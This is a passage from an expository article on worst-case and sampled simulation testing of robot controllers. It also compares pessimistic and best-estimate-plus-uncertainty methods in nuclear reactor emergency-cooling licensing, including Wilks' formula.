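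### Ways to search the range

A full grid is the simplest search. For the braking robot, it might use nine values of μ, from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05. The engineer must also account for the values between grid points, and can do so if there is a known limit on how fast the harm changes with μ. The robot's stopping distance changes by at most 2.3 metres per unit of μ, and no value of μ is more than 0.025 from a grid point, so adding 6 centimetres to the worst grid result covers the whole range. Contact often rules out such a limit, because a wheel may clear a ledge at one value of μ and catch on it at the next. Full grids also suit only a few parameters, since each new parameter multiplies the number of runs.

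Searching only the corners takes far fewer runs. With two parameters, the range is a rectangle, and the engineer tries the four combinations of extreme values. This finds the worst case if the harm changes in only one direction as any one parameter increases and the others stay fixed. From any point in the rectangle, the engineer could move the first parameter to whichever end is worse, then do the same with the second. Neither move reduces the harm, and the second ends at a corner, so some corner is at least as bad as the starting point.

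Random sampling works as easily with many parameters as with one. It seldom finds the exact worst case, but if a few hundred draws are all safe, the dangerous part of the range is probably small. A short formula gives the number of draws needed for any desired confidence.

Optimisation uses earlier results to choose which parameter values to simulate next, typically values close to those that gave the worst outcome. It can reach a maximum in far fewer runs than a grid search, but it may stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere.

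A trained adversary is a second learned controller that chooses disturbances, such as pushes, during a run. It is rewarded for causing harm, so it learns to push when the robot is least able to recover. According to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an adversary rewarded only for harm nearly always pushes as hard as it is allowed to. It may then miss a weaker push that does more damage, just as testing only the ends of a parameter's range misses the values in between. The paper proposes also rewarding the adversary for using weaker disturbances, so that it looks for the smallest one that still causes a failure.

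A grid search can prove that the model is safe over the whole range if the engineer knows how fast the outcome can change between grid points. A corner search can do so if harm only rises or only falls as each parameter increases. The other searches can prove that the model is unsafe, but they can miss a danger, so finding none does not prove that it is safe.

### The ramp that is safe at both ends

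Suppose a delivery robot has to climb a 10-metre ramp that steepens evenly from 5 degrees at the foot to 25 degrees at the top. People may walk behind the robot, so it must never slide backwards. Nobody has measured the coefficient of friction, which could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6.

If the robot moves slowly and all its weight rests on driven wheels, it can climb a slope of angle α as long as μ is at least tan α. The tangent of 5 degrees is about 0.09 and that of 25 degrees is about 0.47. If μ is below 0.09, the robot can't start the climb, so it fails its task but does no harm. If μ is above 0.47, it crosses the ramp. If μ is between these values, it climbs until the slope is too steep. Its wheels then spin and it slides back, because spinning wheels usually grip less than rolling ones.

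| μ | Where the wheels lose their grip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at the foot | stays at the bottom |
| 0.2 | after 3.2 m | slides back |
| 0.3 | after 5.8 m | slides back |
| 0.4 | after 8.4 m | slides back |
| 0.6 | nowhere | crosses |

A corner search tests only friction coefficients of 0.05 and 0.6, so it wrongly finds the robot safe. As friction increases from 0.05, the outcome gets worse because the robot climbs higher before it slides back. The most harmful value is just below 0.47, where the robot slides from almost the top, but just above 0.47 the robot comes to no harm.

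Adding the middle of the range, 0.325, would expose this danger, but other dangers occur over a narrower range of μ. If the ramp steepens only from 5 to 7 degrees, the robot slides back only for μ between about 0.09 and 0.12. A grid at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on misses this band. Twenty random draws miss it about 27 per cent of the time.

An optimiser can fail on the ramp too. If it starts at μ = 0.6 and tries 0.58, the robot crosses both times and the harm stays at zero, so the results don't show which direction to search. The engineer can help by having the optimiser minimise a graded measure, such as the smallest amount of spare grip anywhere on the ramp. This is 0.13 at μ = 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.58, so the optimiser keeps lowering μ until the spare grip runs out at 0.47.

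### Noise inside, parameters outside

A sweep deals with quantities that are fixed but unknown, and noise deals with chance. Most real problems involve both, and an engineer can combine the two methods as follows:

1. Write the safety requirement as a harm J with a permitted limit.
2. List the uncertain quantities. Put those that are fixed but unknown into θ and those that vary by chance into the noise w.
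3. Choose one value of θ from the range.
4. Keep θ fixed and run the simulator many times, say 1,000, with fresh noise each time.
5. Sort the harms and take a high quantile. For the 99 per cent quantile of 1,000 runs, this is about the tenth-worst result, or a slightly worse one to allow for sampling error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other values of θ, and keep the largest quantile.
7. Accept the machine if this number is within the limit.

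As a formula, the result is

H = max over θ in Θ of Q₉₉[ J(θ, w) ],

where Q₉₉ is the harm that 99 per cent of the runs with that θ don't exceed. Whichever value in the range turns out to be true, at most about one run in a hundred is worse than H, if the noise is realistic and the search over θ was thorough.

Drawing θ and w together and taking one quantile of all the runs is quicker, but it can hide a danger that arises only at some values of θ. Suppose the braking robot's friction μ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 as before, and its brakes respond after a random delay with a mean of 0.05 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.01 seconds. The wall is 80 centimetres away. If every value of μ is equally likely, the robot hits the wall in only about 0.2 per cent of the pooled runs, but on a floor with μ = 0.3 it hits the wall in about 15 per cent. The combined procedure, which takes the worst quantile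 over the range of μ, gives H = 83 centimetres and rejects the robot because this exceeds the distance to the wall.

The pooled figure is right for a company that sends robots to hundreds of floors spread evenly over the range and cares only about the total number of crashes, but it is of little use to the owner of the most slippery floor.

### Parameters that change or depend on each other

Each run so far has used a single value of μ, but a real ramp may be dry at the foot and icy further up. A sweep over constant values can therefore miss a failure, even if it tries every one of them. With μ = 0.6 throughout, the robot crosses, and with μ = 0.05 throughout, it never starts. But if μ drops from 0.6 to 0.05 halfway up, the robot climbs to the ice and may slide back.

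One remedy is to sweep over maps of the floor, with the size, position and friction of each patch as parameters. A more cautious one is to let the friction take any value in its range at every step and look for the worst sequence. Robust Markov decision processes apply the second idea to learning. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the controller chooses an action a in each state s, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with known probabilities. In the robust version, the probabilities are known only to lie in some set 𝒫(s, a), and the controller assumes the worst member of the set:

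V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · E_P V(s′) ].

V(s) is the total reward the controller can count on from state s, E_P is the average under the probabilities P, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search* (Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2021) describes this approach as optimising a pessimistic objective. It traces versions of the approach back to 2005, when a controller learned to correct for disturbances generated by a second learner.

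The robust formula usually allows the worst-case parameters to differ from state to state, which can be too pessimistic. For example, a robot may have to pull away quickly from a forklift and then take a bend without tipping. The formula can assume a slippery floor at the start, where the robot needs grip to accelerate, and a grippy floor in the bend, where too much grip can tip it over, although no uniform floor is both.

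Charvet and colleagues tried to get similar protection from noise. Suppose that changing the parameters by δ changes the next state by at most Kδ. If a learning program assumes noise of at least size σ at every step, this noise is large enough to cover any parameter error up to σ/K. However, the argument covers only single steps, and as in the example of the robot on the sloping floor, that isn't enough for a whole run. In their tests with a simulated pendulum, the noise instead helped mainly by preventing training runs that went badly wrong. Under the strongest perturbations, a minimum noise level of 0.1 hardly changed the median number of safety violations (24 instead of 25), but it reduced the standard deviation from 10 to 3.

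Parameters may also depend on each other. In cold weather, ice makes the yard slippery and the battery loses voltage. If the simulator draws friction and voltage independently, both fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in one run out of a hundred, but if cold causes both, the true rate may be closer to one in ten. A worst-case sweep over all combinations avoids this underestimate because it includes low friction with low voltage, however rarely they occur together.

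If each parameter varies independently over its own range, the simulation can include combinations that can't occur. When people stack boxes on a robot, its mass and the height of its centre of mass increase together, but independent ranges also include an empty robot with a very high centre of mass. If that combination gives the worst outcome, the result is a false alarm. The engineer can avoid this by varying the number of boxes and calculating the mass and height from it.

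### A filter that re-simulates critical moments

Sweeps take a lot of computing because each parameter value needs a full run. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of this computing in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*. Their safety filter checks a planned movement before a robot carries it out. In the test, one simulated arm picked up a box and handed it to another, and the filter was not given the box's mass or its friction against the grippers.

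The filter first simulates the whole movement once, using the best estimates of the mass and friction. At each step, it calculates how close the robot is to failing, on a scale from 0 to 1. For slipping, this is the sideways force on the box divided by the largest force that friction could resist. For the motors, it is the current torque divided by the maximum torque. The filter then picks the moments when the robot is closest to failing. The researchers reported two, one while the first arm was lifting the box and one just after the handover, when the second arm had to stop the box from dropping. From each of these states, the filter simulated a single time step for every combination of 48 mass values and 48 friction values, 2,304 in all.

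The score for each moment is the average over these combinations, weighted by their probability. The filter accepts a movement if every score is below 0.75. Slipping scored 0.733 and the motors 0.781, so the filter rejected the movement. A real robot could then lift the box a little to learn more about it. The researchers imitated this by narrowing the assumed ranges and shifting the best estimates towards a lighter box with a better grip. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the filter accepted the movement.

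Because the score is a mean, the filter is not conservative for the requirement "never drop the box". If there is a 40 per cent probability of a combination that scores 1 and a 60 per cent probability of one that scores 0.5, the mean is 0.7, and the filter accepts a movement that has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the point of failure. The researchers could have taken the maximum over the same 2,304 results without more simulation. With ranges as wide as theirs, though, a worst-case filter would probably reject nearly every movement until the robot had tested the box.

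The shortcut has a weakness, because each re-simulated step starts from the state the robot reaches with the estimated box. With a much heavier box, the arm would already have sagged or the box would have slipped. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several full runs with different estimates. They also state that the method gives no absolute guarantee, and they tested it only in simulation.

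The savings are large, however. By their estimate, a simulator that runs ten times faster than real time on 100 parallel threads could complete 1,000 full runs in the time the movement takes. If it re-simulates only one step in a thousand, it could check a million combinations. (Their own desktop computer managed 1.8 times real time without any tuning.)

### A balancing wheel on 500 simulated floors

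*Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues, 2026) measures what a worst-case calculation adds to a controller. The machine is a commercial one-wheeled board that balances itself in a way the researchers can't inspect or change. They added a sliding weight, which makes the board speed up or slow down, and a flywheel, which turns it in short pulses. A pulse turns the board only if it overcomes the friction between the tyre and the floor.

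A controlling program, the supervisor, had to steer the board past three goals in an area of 5 by 4 metres without leaving the area or coming within 60 centimetres of a person there. The supervisor brakes when its predicted braking path would violate either rule. The cautious version uses the longest stopping distance over a range of values for two parameters: the board's response to the weight, which may be up to 20 per cent stronger or weaker than estimated, and its lag, which may be up to 30 per cent longer or shorter. It checks only the four combinations of extreme values. At 35 centimetres per second, the best estimates give a stopping distance of 53 centimetres and the worst combination gives 63. The cautious version also allows for drift in the board's direction and updates its estimate of the friction after each pulse. If turning seems certain to fail, it stops the board and ends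 the attempt.

The researchers ran three versions of the supervisor on the same 500 simulated boards, each with its own parameters. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Result | Ignoring friction | Best estimates | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 1.8 | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| Broke a safety rule | 20.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Ran out of time | 77.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Stopped and gave up | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

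Caution made the board safer and more successful here, because a run that breaks a safety rule also counts as a failed mission. Most of the gain came from the worst-case stopping distance. When the researchers added only that to the best-estimate version, violations fell from 7.2 to 2.2 per cent.

On a floor with more friction, the flywheel could seldom turn the board. The cautious version gave up in 94.6 per cent of runs and never broke a safety rule. The version that used best estimates kept trying until time ran out in 96.6 per cent of runs and broke a rule in 2 per cent. The cautious version completed 0.4 per cent of its missions, compared with 1.4 per cent for the other, so it lost very few successes by giving up.

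The 500 boards came from the same models that the supervisor used, so this part of the study can't show whether the models are right, as Harwani and colleagues state. They therefore ran further tests, with 300 runs each. When a parameter lay outside the assumed range, for example with twice the assumed lag, the worst-case calculation still helped but gave clearly weaker protection. The cautious version broke a rule in 6 to 12.3 per cent of these runs, compared with 20.7 to 37 per cent for the version with best estimates.

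Changes to the model's structure had very uneven effects. When the friction depended on the direction of the turn, the cautious version gave up more often but rarely broke a rule. The most harmful change was to how the board responds to the weight. In the supervisor's model, the weight's position determines the speed. In one test, it determined the acceleration instead, and both versions broke a safety rule in at least 99 per cent of runs. A wider range for the two parameters would not have covered this error, because the error was in the model's structure.

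The rate of 1.8 per cent is also an average over the 500 boards. Each board had its own typical friction, and the torque needed to turn it also varied from pulse to pulse, so the simulation had an outer and an inner layer of uncertainty, like the combined procedure. But the researchers pooled the results, so the figure doesn't show how often the worst boards would break a rule. The models also have little evidence behind them. The friction model is based on 24 pulses on one wooden surface, and the researchers assumed the lag instead of measuring it. They did not run the supervisor on the real board, and they present the percentages to compare designs, not to forecast.

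### Worst-case scores and real robots

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, compared worst-case scores with results on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They wanted to choose which of several trained controllers to put on the robot. They ran each controller in simulation and recorded how often each level of reward occurred. They then calculated how low the average reward could fall if these frequencies differed in reality by up to a fixed amount, k. This calculation gives more weight to the low-reward moments of a run without further simulation.

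They compared the resulting rankings with the real ones, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For 13 controllers that made the robot step on the spot, the plain simulation and a simulation with a trained adversary pushing the robot both scored below 0.25. The worst-case score reached 0.55 with the best choice of k. Five other controllers had to walk over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. When the researchers judged them only on stability, the correlation rose from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. When they used a broader measure of performance, the plain simulation already ranked all five correctly.

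These figures are encouraging at most, because the tests used only 5 and 13 controllers and the best k was known only afterwards. Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the worst-case ranking is never less reliable than the plain one, but it assumes that giving bad outcomes more weight makes the results vary less, which isn't true in general. If a robot falls in 1 per cent of runs and the calculation raises this to 10 per cent, the variance rises from about 0.01 to 0.09. The trained adversary's failure is still informative. The adversary drove the robot into states that the robot never reached in the real tests, so resistance to such attacks was a poor guide to ordinary walking.

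### Training against the range

A learning program can use the same scores as a test. In dynamics randomisation, the method of Peng and colleagues, the simulator draws new parameters for each training run and the program maximises the mean reward. The resulting controller works in many conditions but may fail in some. Suppose a robot has half a metre in which to stop, on floors with μ between 0.1 and 0.7. It earns points equal to its speed in metres per second if it stops in time and nothing if it crashes. If all floors are equally likely, the mean reward is highest at about 1.5 metres per second, and the robot crashes on 22 per cent of the floors. If the program instead maximises the reward on the worst floor, the robot travels at just under 1 metre per second, which is a third slower but avoids all crashes.

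*EPOpt* (2016) introduced a method that trains on the tail score. The program draws many sets of parameters, simulates a run with each, and learns only from the runs with the lowest rewards, such as the worst tenth. In the braking example, this also leads to a speed just under 1 metre per second, because even a few crashes greatly lower the average of the worst tenth.

Treede's master's thesis, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, compared EPOpt with adversarial training, in which the controller and an adversary learn in turns. The task was for a robot arm to keep a ball in the middle of a plate. A controller trained with only the best-estimate parameters was already quite robust, and each method made it more robust for some parameter values and less so for others. The EPOpt controller was more cautious. It coped better with low friction, where the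 ball rolls away easily, but couldn't solve the task with strong friction. The adversarial controller moved the plate more aggressively and had the opposite strengths. Both worked on the real robot. Treede preferred the cautious controller and suggested centring its training range on a higher friction than the measured value, which would probably make it more robust overall.

Stanton and colleagues trained controllers against an adversary that could shift the simulated robot's state slightly after every step. They then tested the controllers with different friction or mass, which the adversary had never changed directly. On three of five simulated walking and running tasks, these controllers kept a high reward over a wider range of values than ordinary ones did, and lost almost no reward under normal conditions. On the other two, including the humanoid, there was little or no gain. The researchers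 had trouble finding one adversary strength that suited every task, because too strong an adversary can stop the controller from learning anything.

Training can also concentrate on the worst starting states. *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model of the robot to calculate a safety envelope, a region that the state should never leave, shaped like an ellipse in two dimensions. Training runs start on the edge of this envelope. A state has to cross the edge to get out, so a controller that turns the robot back from every point on the edge also keeps in states that start inside. This doesn't guarantee safety, because training uses only a sparse selection of edge points and a state can jump across the edge within one time step. In tests with a simulated drone, controllers trained this way kept the state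 inside the envelope from far more starting points than those trained from random starts.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, combined an adversary with the set calculations of reachability analysis. The controller and the adversary train together in simulation. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value meaning failure. The training aims at the solution of

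V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) },

where f gives the next state, u is the controller's action and d the disturbance. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. The program also keeps a ranking of earlier versions of both players and retains the best, so that a controller can't succeed merely by exploiting the weaknesses of its latest opponent.

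V and both players are neural networks, so they may be wrong. The strictest version of the method therefore uses the trained controller only as a fallback. Before a car carries out a planned action, the program simulates that action followed by the fallback, then surrounds the predicted path with sets that contain every deviation a disturbance within the stated limit could cause. The car may carry out the action only if none of these sets touches an obstacle. In tests on a simulated car with five variables, Hsu and colleagues report no violations with this version. Simpler versions, which relied on the learned V or on simulated contests with the adversary, occasionally failed. Five variables is about the most for which a computer can calculate V almost exactly, so the researchers could check the learned result.

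For a walking robot with 36 variables, no such check exists, and training is less dependable. *MADR* (2025) notes that adversarial training is often brittle and may not converge. *MAGICS* (2024) proposes a variant of ISAACS that provably converges if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium between the players. At such an equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change to its network, but a very different attack might still succeed.

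*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a safety filter on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a trained adversary could push any point on the robot's torso in any direction with a force of up to 30 newtons. The filter adjusted the commands of an ordinary walking controller and succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives. One alternative often got the robot across but was not required to keep it safe afterwards, so the robot could still fall on landing or while regaining its balance. All the pushes came from one adversary, so a 30-newton push that it never found during training could still bring the robot down.

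## Pessimistic assumptions or random sampling: lessons from reactor safety

Regulators judge a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling largely by simulation, because nobody can break the main pipe of a working reactor to check the simulator. Robotics researchers, by contrast, can check theirs by letting a walking robot fall a few times. The United States has prescribed pessimistic assumptions for reactor cooling simulations since 1974. Since 1988 it has also accepted realistic simulators if engineers estimate how uncertain the results are, which they often do by random sampling. Both approaches are still in use, and together they form the longest record of deliberately cautious simulation.

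### A broken pipe

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from thousands of fuel rods. Each rod is a thin zirconium-alloy tube, called the cladding, filled with uranium oxide pellets. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the ordinary pumps can replace it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires engineers to consider breaks of many sizes, up to a clean break of the largest pipe with water escaping from both ends.

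In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, the water is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because of the pressure. When a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes into steam and rushes out, a stage called blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat, at about 4 per cent of full power after a minute. Emergency systems inject fresh water, which first fills the bottom of the vessel. In the last stage, called reflood, the water rises through the hot core.

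Safety depends on how hot the cladding gets before water covers it again. When hot, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and turns the metal into brittle oxide. US rules therefore limit the calculated peak temperature of the cladding to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The calculated oxidation may not exceed 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the calculated hydrogen may not exceed 1 per cent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the emergency systems must keep removing its heat for as long as necessary.

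### The assumptions in Appendix K

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first allowed only one kind of simulator. It had to follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, which by the NRC's count describes about 40 required or acceptable features. D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, explains why licensing began with pessimistic simulators and inputs: the physics was complicated, computers were limited and data were scarce. These are some of the prescribed assumptions:

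| Quantity or process | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 2 per cent above the licensed level | The fuel starts with more heat |
| Heat from fission products | 1.2 times a 1971 draft standard, as if the reactor had always been running | The fuel heats up faster |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | A 1962 formula, the Baker-Just equation, with an unlimited supply of steam | More heat and more oxide |
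| Emergency water injected early in blowdown | None of it stays in the vessel | The core refills later |
| Slow reflood, below one inch per second | Only steam cools the rods | The rods lose less heat |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has occurred | Less water arrives |

Another important assumption concerns boiling. A hot surface under water cools best when bubbles form on it and break away, but if too much heat flows, the steam forms an insulating layer. Once the simulator predicts that efficient boiling has stopped at some point on a rod, Appendix K forbids the simulator from letting it resume there during blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would justify it.

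In a rough calculation for a core with 100 tonnes of fuel and a full thermal power of 3,400 megawatts, the fuel warms by about 4.5 °C per second one minute after the chain reaction stops, assuming no heat escapes. The pessimistic assumptions multiply the heat by 1.02 and by 1.2, which raises the rate to about 5.5 °C per second. Over a minute at these rates, they add about 60 °C to the calculated temperature.

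Appendix K also requires parameter sweeps. Engineers must try at least three values, from 0.6 to 1.0, for a coefficient that controls how fast water leaves the break. If the cladding seems to get hottest at an even lower value, they must extend the range until they find the maximum. They also assume that the main pumps have seized if this gives the highest cladding temperature, and that they spin freely otherwise.

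Extra caution costs reactor owners money, so they have an incentive to replace it with measurements. Travers (1999), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the NRC's commissioners to relax the 2 per cent allowance on power, so that reactors could make small, profitable increases in output. Under Appendix K, owners may now use a smaller allowance if they show that it covers the error of the plant's instruments. If the instruments are accurate to 0.5 per cent, for example, the licensed power can rise by about 1.5 per cent while the simulated power stays the same.

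### From pessimistic to realistic simulators

The 1988 amendment followed 14 years of experiments that, according to the NRC, had greatly improved the understanding of emergency cooling. Owners may now use a simulator that describes the accident realistically if they estimate the uncertainty of its results and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

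Modro (2015), in *Conservative versus Best Estimate Safety Analysis*, a set of training slides for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists four options:

| Option | Simulator | Availability of emergency systems | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| 2. Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| 3. Best estimate | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with uncertainties |
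| 4. Risk-informed | Realistic | Based on probabilities of failure | Realistic, with uncertainties |

Traditional Appendix K analysis is Option 1, and best estimate plus uncertainty is Option 3. In every option except Option 4, engineers assume that important emergency equipment has failed. Under Option 4, engineers studying a plant with four emergency pumps would simulate the accident with four, three, two, one and no pumps working, and assign a probability to each case. The core could exceed a limit in some cases, as long as they were rare enough. When Modro wrote, regulators did not generally use this option for licensing.

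In practice, engineers mix Options 2 and 3. They tend to use realistic values for inputs they have measured well and pessimistic ones where data are scarce. The IAEA's 2019 guide, *SSG-2 (Rev. 1) Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, still covers conservative, combined and best-estimate methods. *BEMUSE Phase V Report* (D'Auria, 2009) lists the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil among the countries that already used best estimate plus uncertainty for licensing, and Canada, the Czech Republic and France among those preparing to.

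### One accident, different temperatures

The two approaches can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a realistic simulator predicts a peak cladding temperature of 900 °C. Four uncertain quantities, such as the decay heat and the speed of reflood, could each raise or lower this by up to 100 °C, and their effects add up. If an engineer sets all four to their worst values, the result is 1,300 °C, almost 100 °C above the limit. If the engineer instead treats them as independent, with every value in each range equally likely, 95 per cent of the combinations stay below about 1,090 °C, more than 110 °C under the limit.

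Neither has made a mistake. About 0.2 per cent of the combinations exceed 1,204 °C, which the colleague's requirement allows and the first engineer's does not. But the colleague assumed the four quantities were independent. If one hidden cause moved them all together, the 95 per cent figure would be 1,260 °C, and the reactor would fail the colleague's requirement too.

Realistic simulators can also disagree with each other. BEMUSE, an international exercise that began in 2004, compared how different teams predict a large pipe break and estimate their own uncertainty. According to the *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2011), the teams first simulated experiment L2-5 at LOFT, a test reactor, and then the same kind of accident in a full-sized power plant. LOFT was a natural choice because it is the only facility of its kind with a nuclear core (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency,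 2009). The teams had nothing to check their results for the full-sized plant against.

The plant was Zion 1, a pressurised water reactor in the United States, and thirteen groups from ten countries took part. Their simulators agreed well on the plant's important parameters before the accident. Yet the peak temperatures they predicted without deliberate pessimism differed by up to roughly 260 to 280 °C, about as much as for the LOFT experiment. The teams disagreed most about reflood, especially how long it would last, and the organisers attributed part of this to differences between the simulators.

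US rules treat a change of more than 50 °F (28 °C) in the calculated peak temperature as significant, and an owner who discovers such an error has to report it within 30 days. The teams' results spread over nearly ten times that much. Each team then estimated its uncertainty by varying quantities in its own simulator, which does not necessarily cover the differences between simulators. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency nevertheless judged the methods mature enough for licensing, while stressing that the quality of the results depends on the users' skill and experience.

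### How stacked pessimism can fail

Modro objects that Option 1 gives a result that is conservative "by an unknown amount". If such an analysis gives 1,150 °C, the reactor passes, but the real temperature might be 1,100 or 700. The owner may be giving up useful power for no gain in safety, and nobody can tell how much protection would remain if an assumption turned out to be wrong.

The simulation also gives a distorted picture of the accident, so it is unsuitable for writing emergency procedures. Operators need to know what their instruments will probably show and how long they have to act. Modro says the problem became especially obvious after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted.

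More seriously, a pessimistic input can make the result less pessimistic. After a small break, a mixture of steam and water may cover only the lower part of the fuel rods. A pessimistically high core power produces more steam in the calculation, which makes the mixture swell and cover more of the rods. The calculated peak temperature may then be too low.

In another example, a turbine suddenly stops taking steam and pressure builds up in the reactor. Standard guidance told engineers to start the simulation with the reactor's water at the highest likely temperature. In some plants, a lower temperature was worse because the safety valves on the steam side opened later, so the pressure in the reactor rose higher and could pass the limit of 110 per cent of the design pressure. The robot with two braking strengths crashed for a similar reason, because only a worse starting state triggered its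 stronger braking.

Using pessimistic inputs in a realistic simulator, as in Option 2, is also difficult because the inputs have to be consistent with each other. An engineer who raises the reactor's power also raises the temperature of its water, and then has to change something else, such as the pressure in the steam generators, to carry the extra heat away. That change may not be pessimistic. Modro recommends varying such choices and comparing the results, so the engineer still needs a parameter sweep.

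Pessimism in one part of a simulator may also fail to offset an error in another. Appendix K originally allowed the use of the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for the cooling of very hot rods that turned out to overestimate the cooling in some conditions. Since 1988, newly approved simulators may not use it in those conditions. Simulators approved earlier may still use it until other changes or corrections lower the calculated peak temperature by at least 50 °F. The regulators evidently believed that the pessimism elsewhere in these simulators would outweigh the error unless much of that pessimism was removed.

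Even a perfect calculation of temperature would not ensure safety if the limit were wrong. The limits on temperature and oxidation are proxies for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had found more ways that cladding becomes brittle during an accident. According to the NRC, Ralph Meyer petitioned it in 2022 to abolish the limits on peak temperature and oxidation. Both limits were still in force in July 2026. Extra heat in the simulation may make up for an error in the limits, but nobody chose the amount for that purpose.

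### The case for keeping pessimistic assumptions

Despite these objections, some pessimistic assumptions are worth keeping. Like a parameter sweep, they require no probabilities, and inventing probabilities for a sampling analysis can make the result look more exact than the evidence allows.

Fixed assumptions are also easier for a regulator to check. Confirming that a simulator multiplies the decay heat by 1.2 takes a minute, but judging whether a team has chosen sensible probabilities for dozens of inputs takes much more time and expertise. The team also has a motive to be optimistic, since a narrower range for an input usually gives a more favourable result.

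Appendix K also has a good record. According to Modro, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation was the only part of it that engineers had found to be non-conservative. But this finding applies to individual rules, and the earlier examples show that a rule can be cautious in one accident and not in another. The evidence also comes from experiments, mostly small ones, because no power reactor has suffered the large break that the rules cover. Modro warns that it is difficult to prove that an assumption found cautious in a scaled-down experiment is also cautious in a full-sized reactor, or that several cautious assumptions remain cautious in combination.

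It therefore seems sensible that reactor engineers use both pessimistic assumptions and random sampling. Pessimistic assumptions suit equipment that may fail, and quantities for which engineers know little beyond which direction is worse. When there are enough measurements to support a probability distribution, random sampling wastes less of the reactor's capacity and gives a result with a definite meaning.

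### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic simulation of a pipe break may have dozens of uncertain inputs, far too many to cover with a grid of values. With random sampling, the number of runs an engineer needs does not depend on the number of inputs.

Suppose each run draws all the uncertain inputs afresh from their assumed distributions, and the machine fails in a fraction p of all possible runs. The probability that a single run passes is 1 − p, and the probability that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is larger than some permitted value ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer chooses N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ is no larger than a small number δ, the accepted risk of being fooled by luck. Taking logarithms gives

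N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

If N runs all pass, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε. Reactor engineers call this Wilks' formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. With a confidence of 95 per cent, it gives:

| Failure probability at most | Runs needed, all of which must pass |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
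| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The usual standard in US practice is a 95 per cent probability that the reactor stays within the limits, so 59 runs can be enough. The highest temperature in the 59 runs serves as an upper bound on the temperature that 95 per cent of all runs stay below. In the invented accident, that temperature is actually about 1,090 °C, while the highest of 59 runs would typically be about 1,150 °C. A small sample therefore makes the estimate more cautious. More runs reduce this extra margin, because with 93 runs the engineer can use the second-highest temperature and keep the same confidence.

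The engineer has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the engineer does 59 runs and, if exactly one fails, adds 34 more and applies the rule for 93 runs, which allows one failure. A reactor with a failure probability of 5 per cent would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time, either after the first 59 runs or after all 93, instead of less than 5. Some runs may crash the program because the simulated conditions are extreme, so discarding them may remove the worst results. The cautious choice is to count them as failures.

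The formula limits how often failures occur, but not how severe they are. Even when all 59 runs pass, up to one run in 20 may still exceed the limit, by any amount. The 95 per cent confidence describes the test procedure rather than any individual reactor. Among reactors that fail more than 5 per cent of the time, at most one in 20 will pass by luck. An adversary that searches for harmful conditions may find a failure that random runs miss, but it does not show how often that failure occurs.

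Above all, the result holds only for the assumed distributions. With a wall 66 centimetres away, the braking robot crashes only on floors in the most slippery 2 per cent of the assumed range. If an engineer samples floors evenly from that range, all 59 runs will pass about three times in ten, and the engineer will correctly conclude that at most 5 per cent of runs fail. But if slippery floors are more common in reality than the engineer assumed, the robot may crash more than 5 per cent of the time.

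### The same bounds for robots

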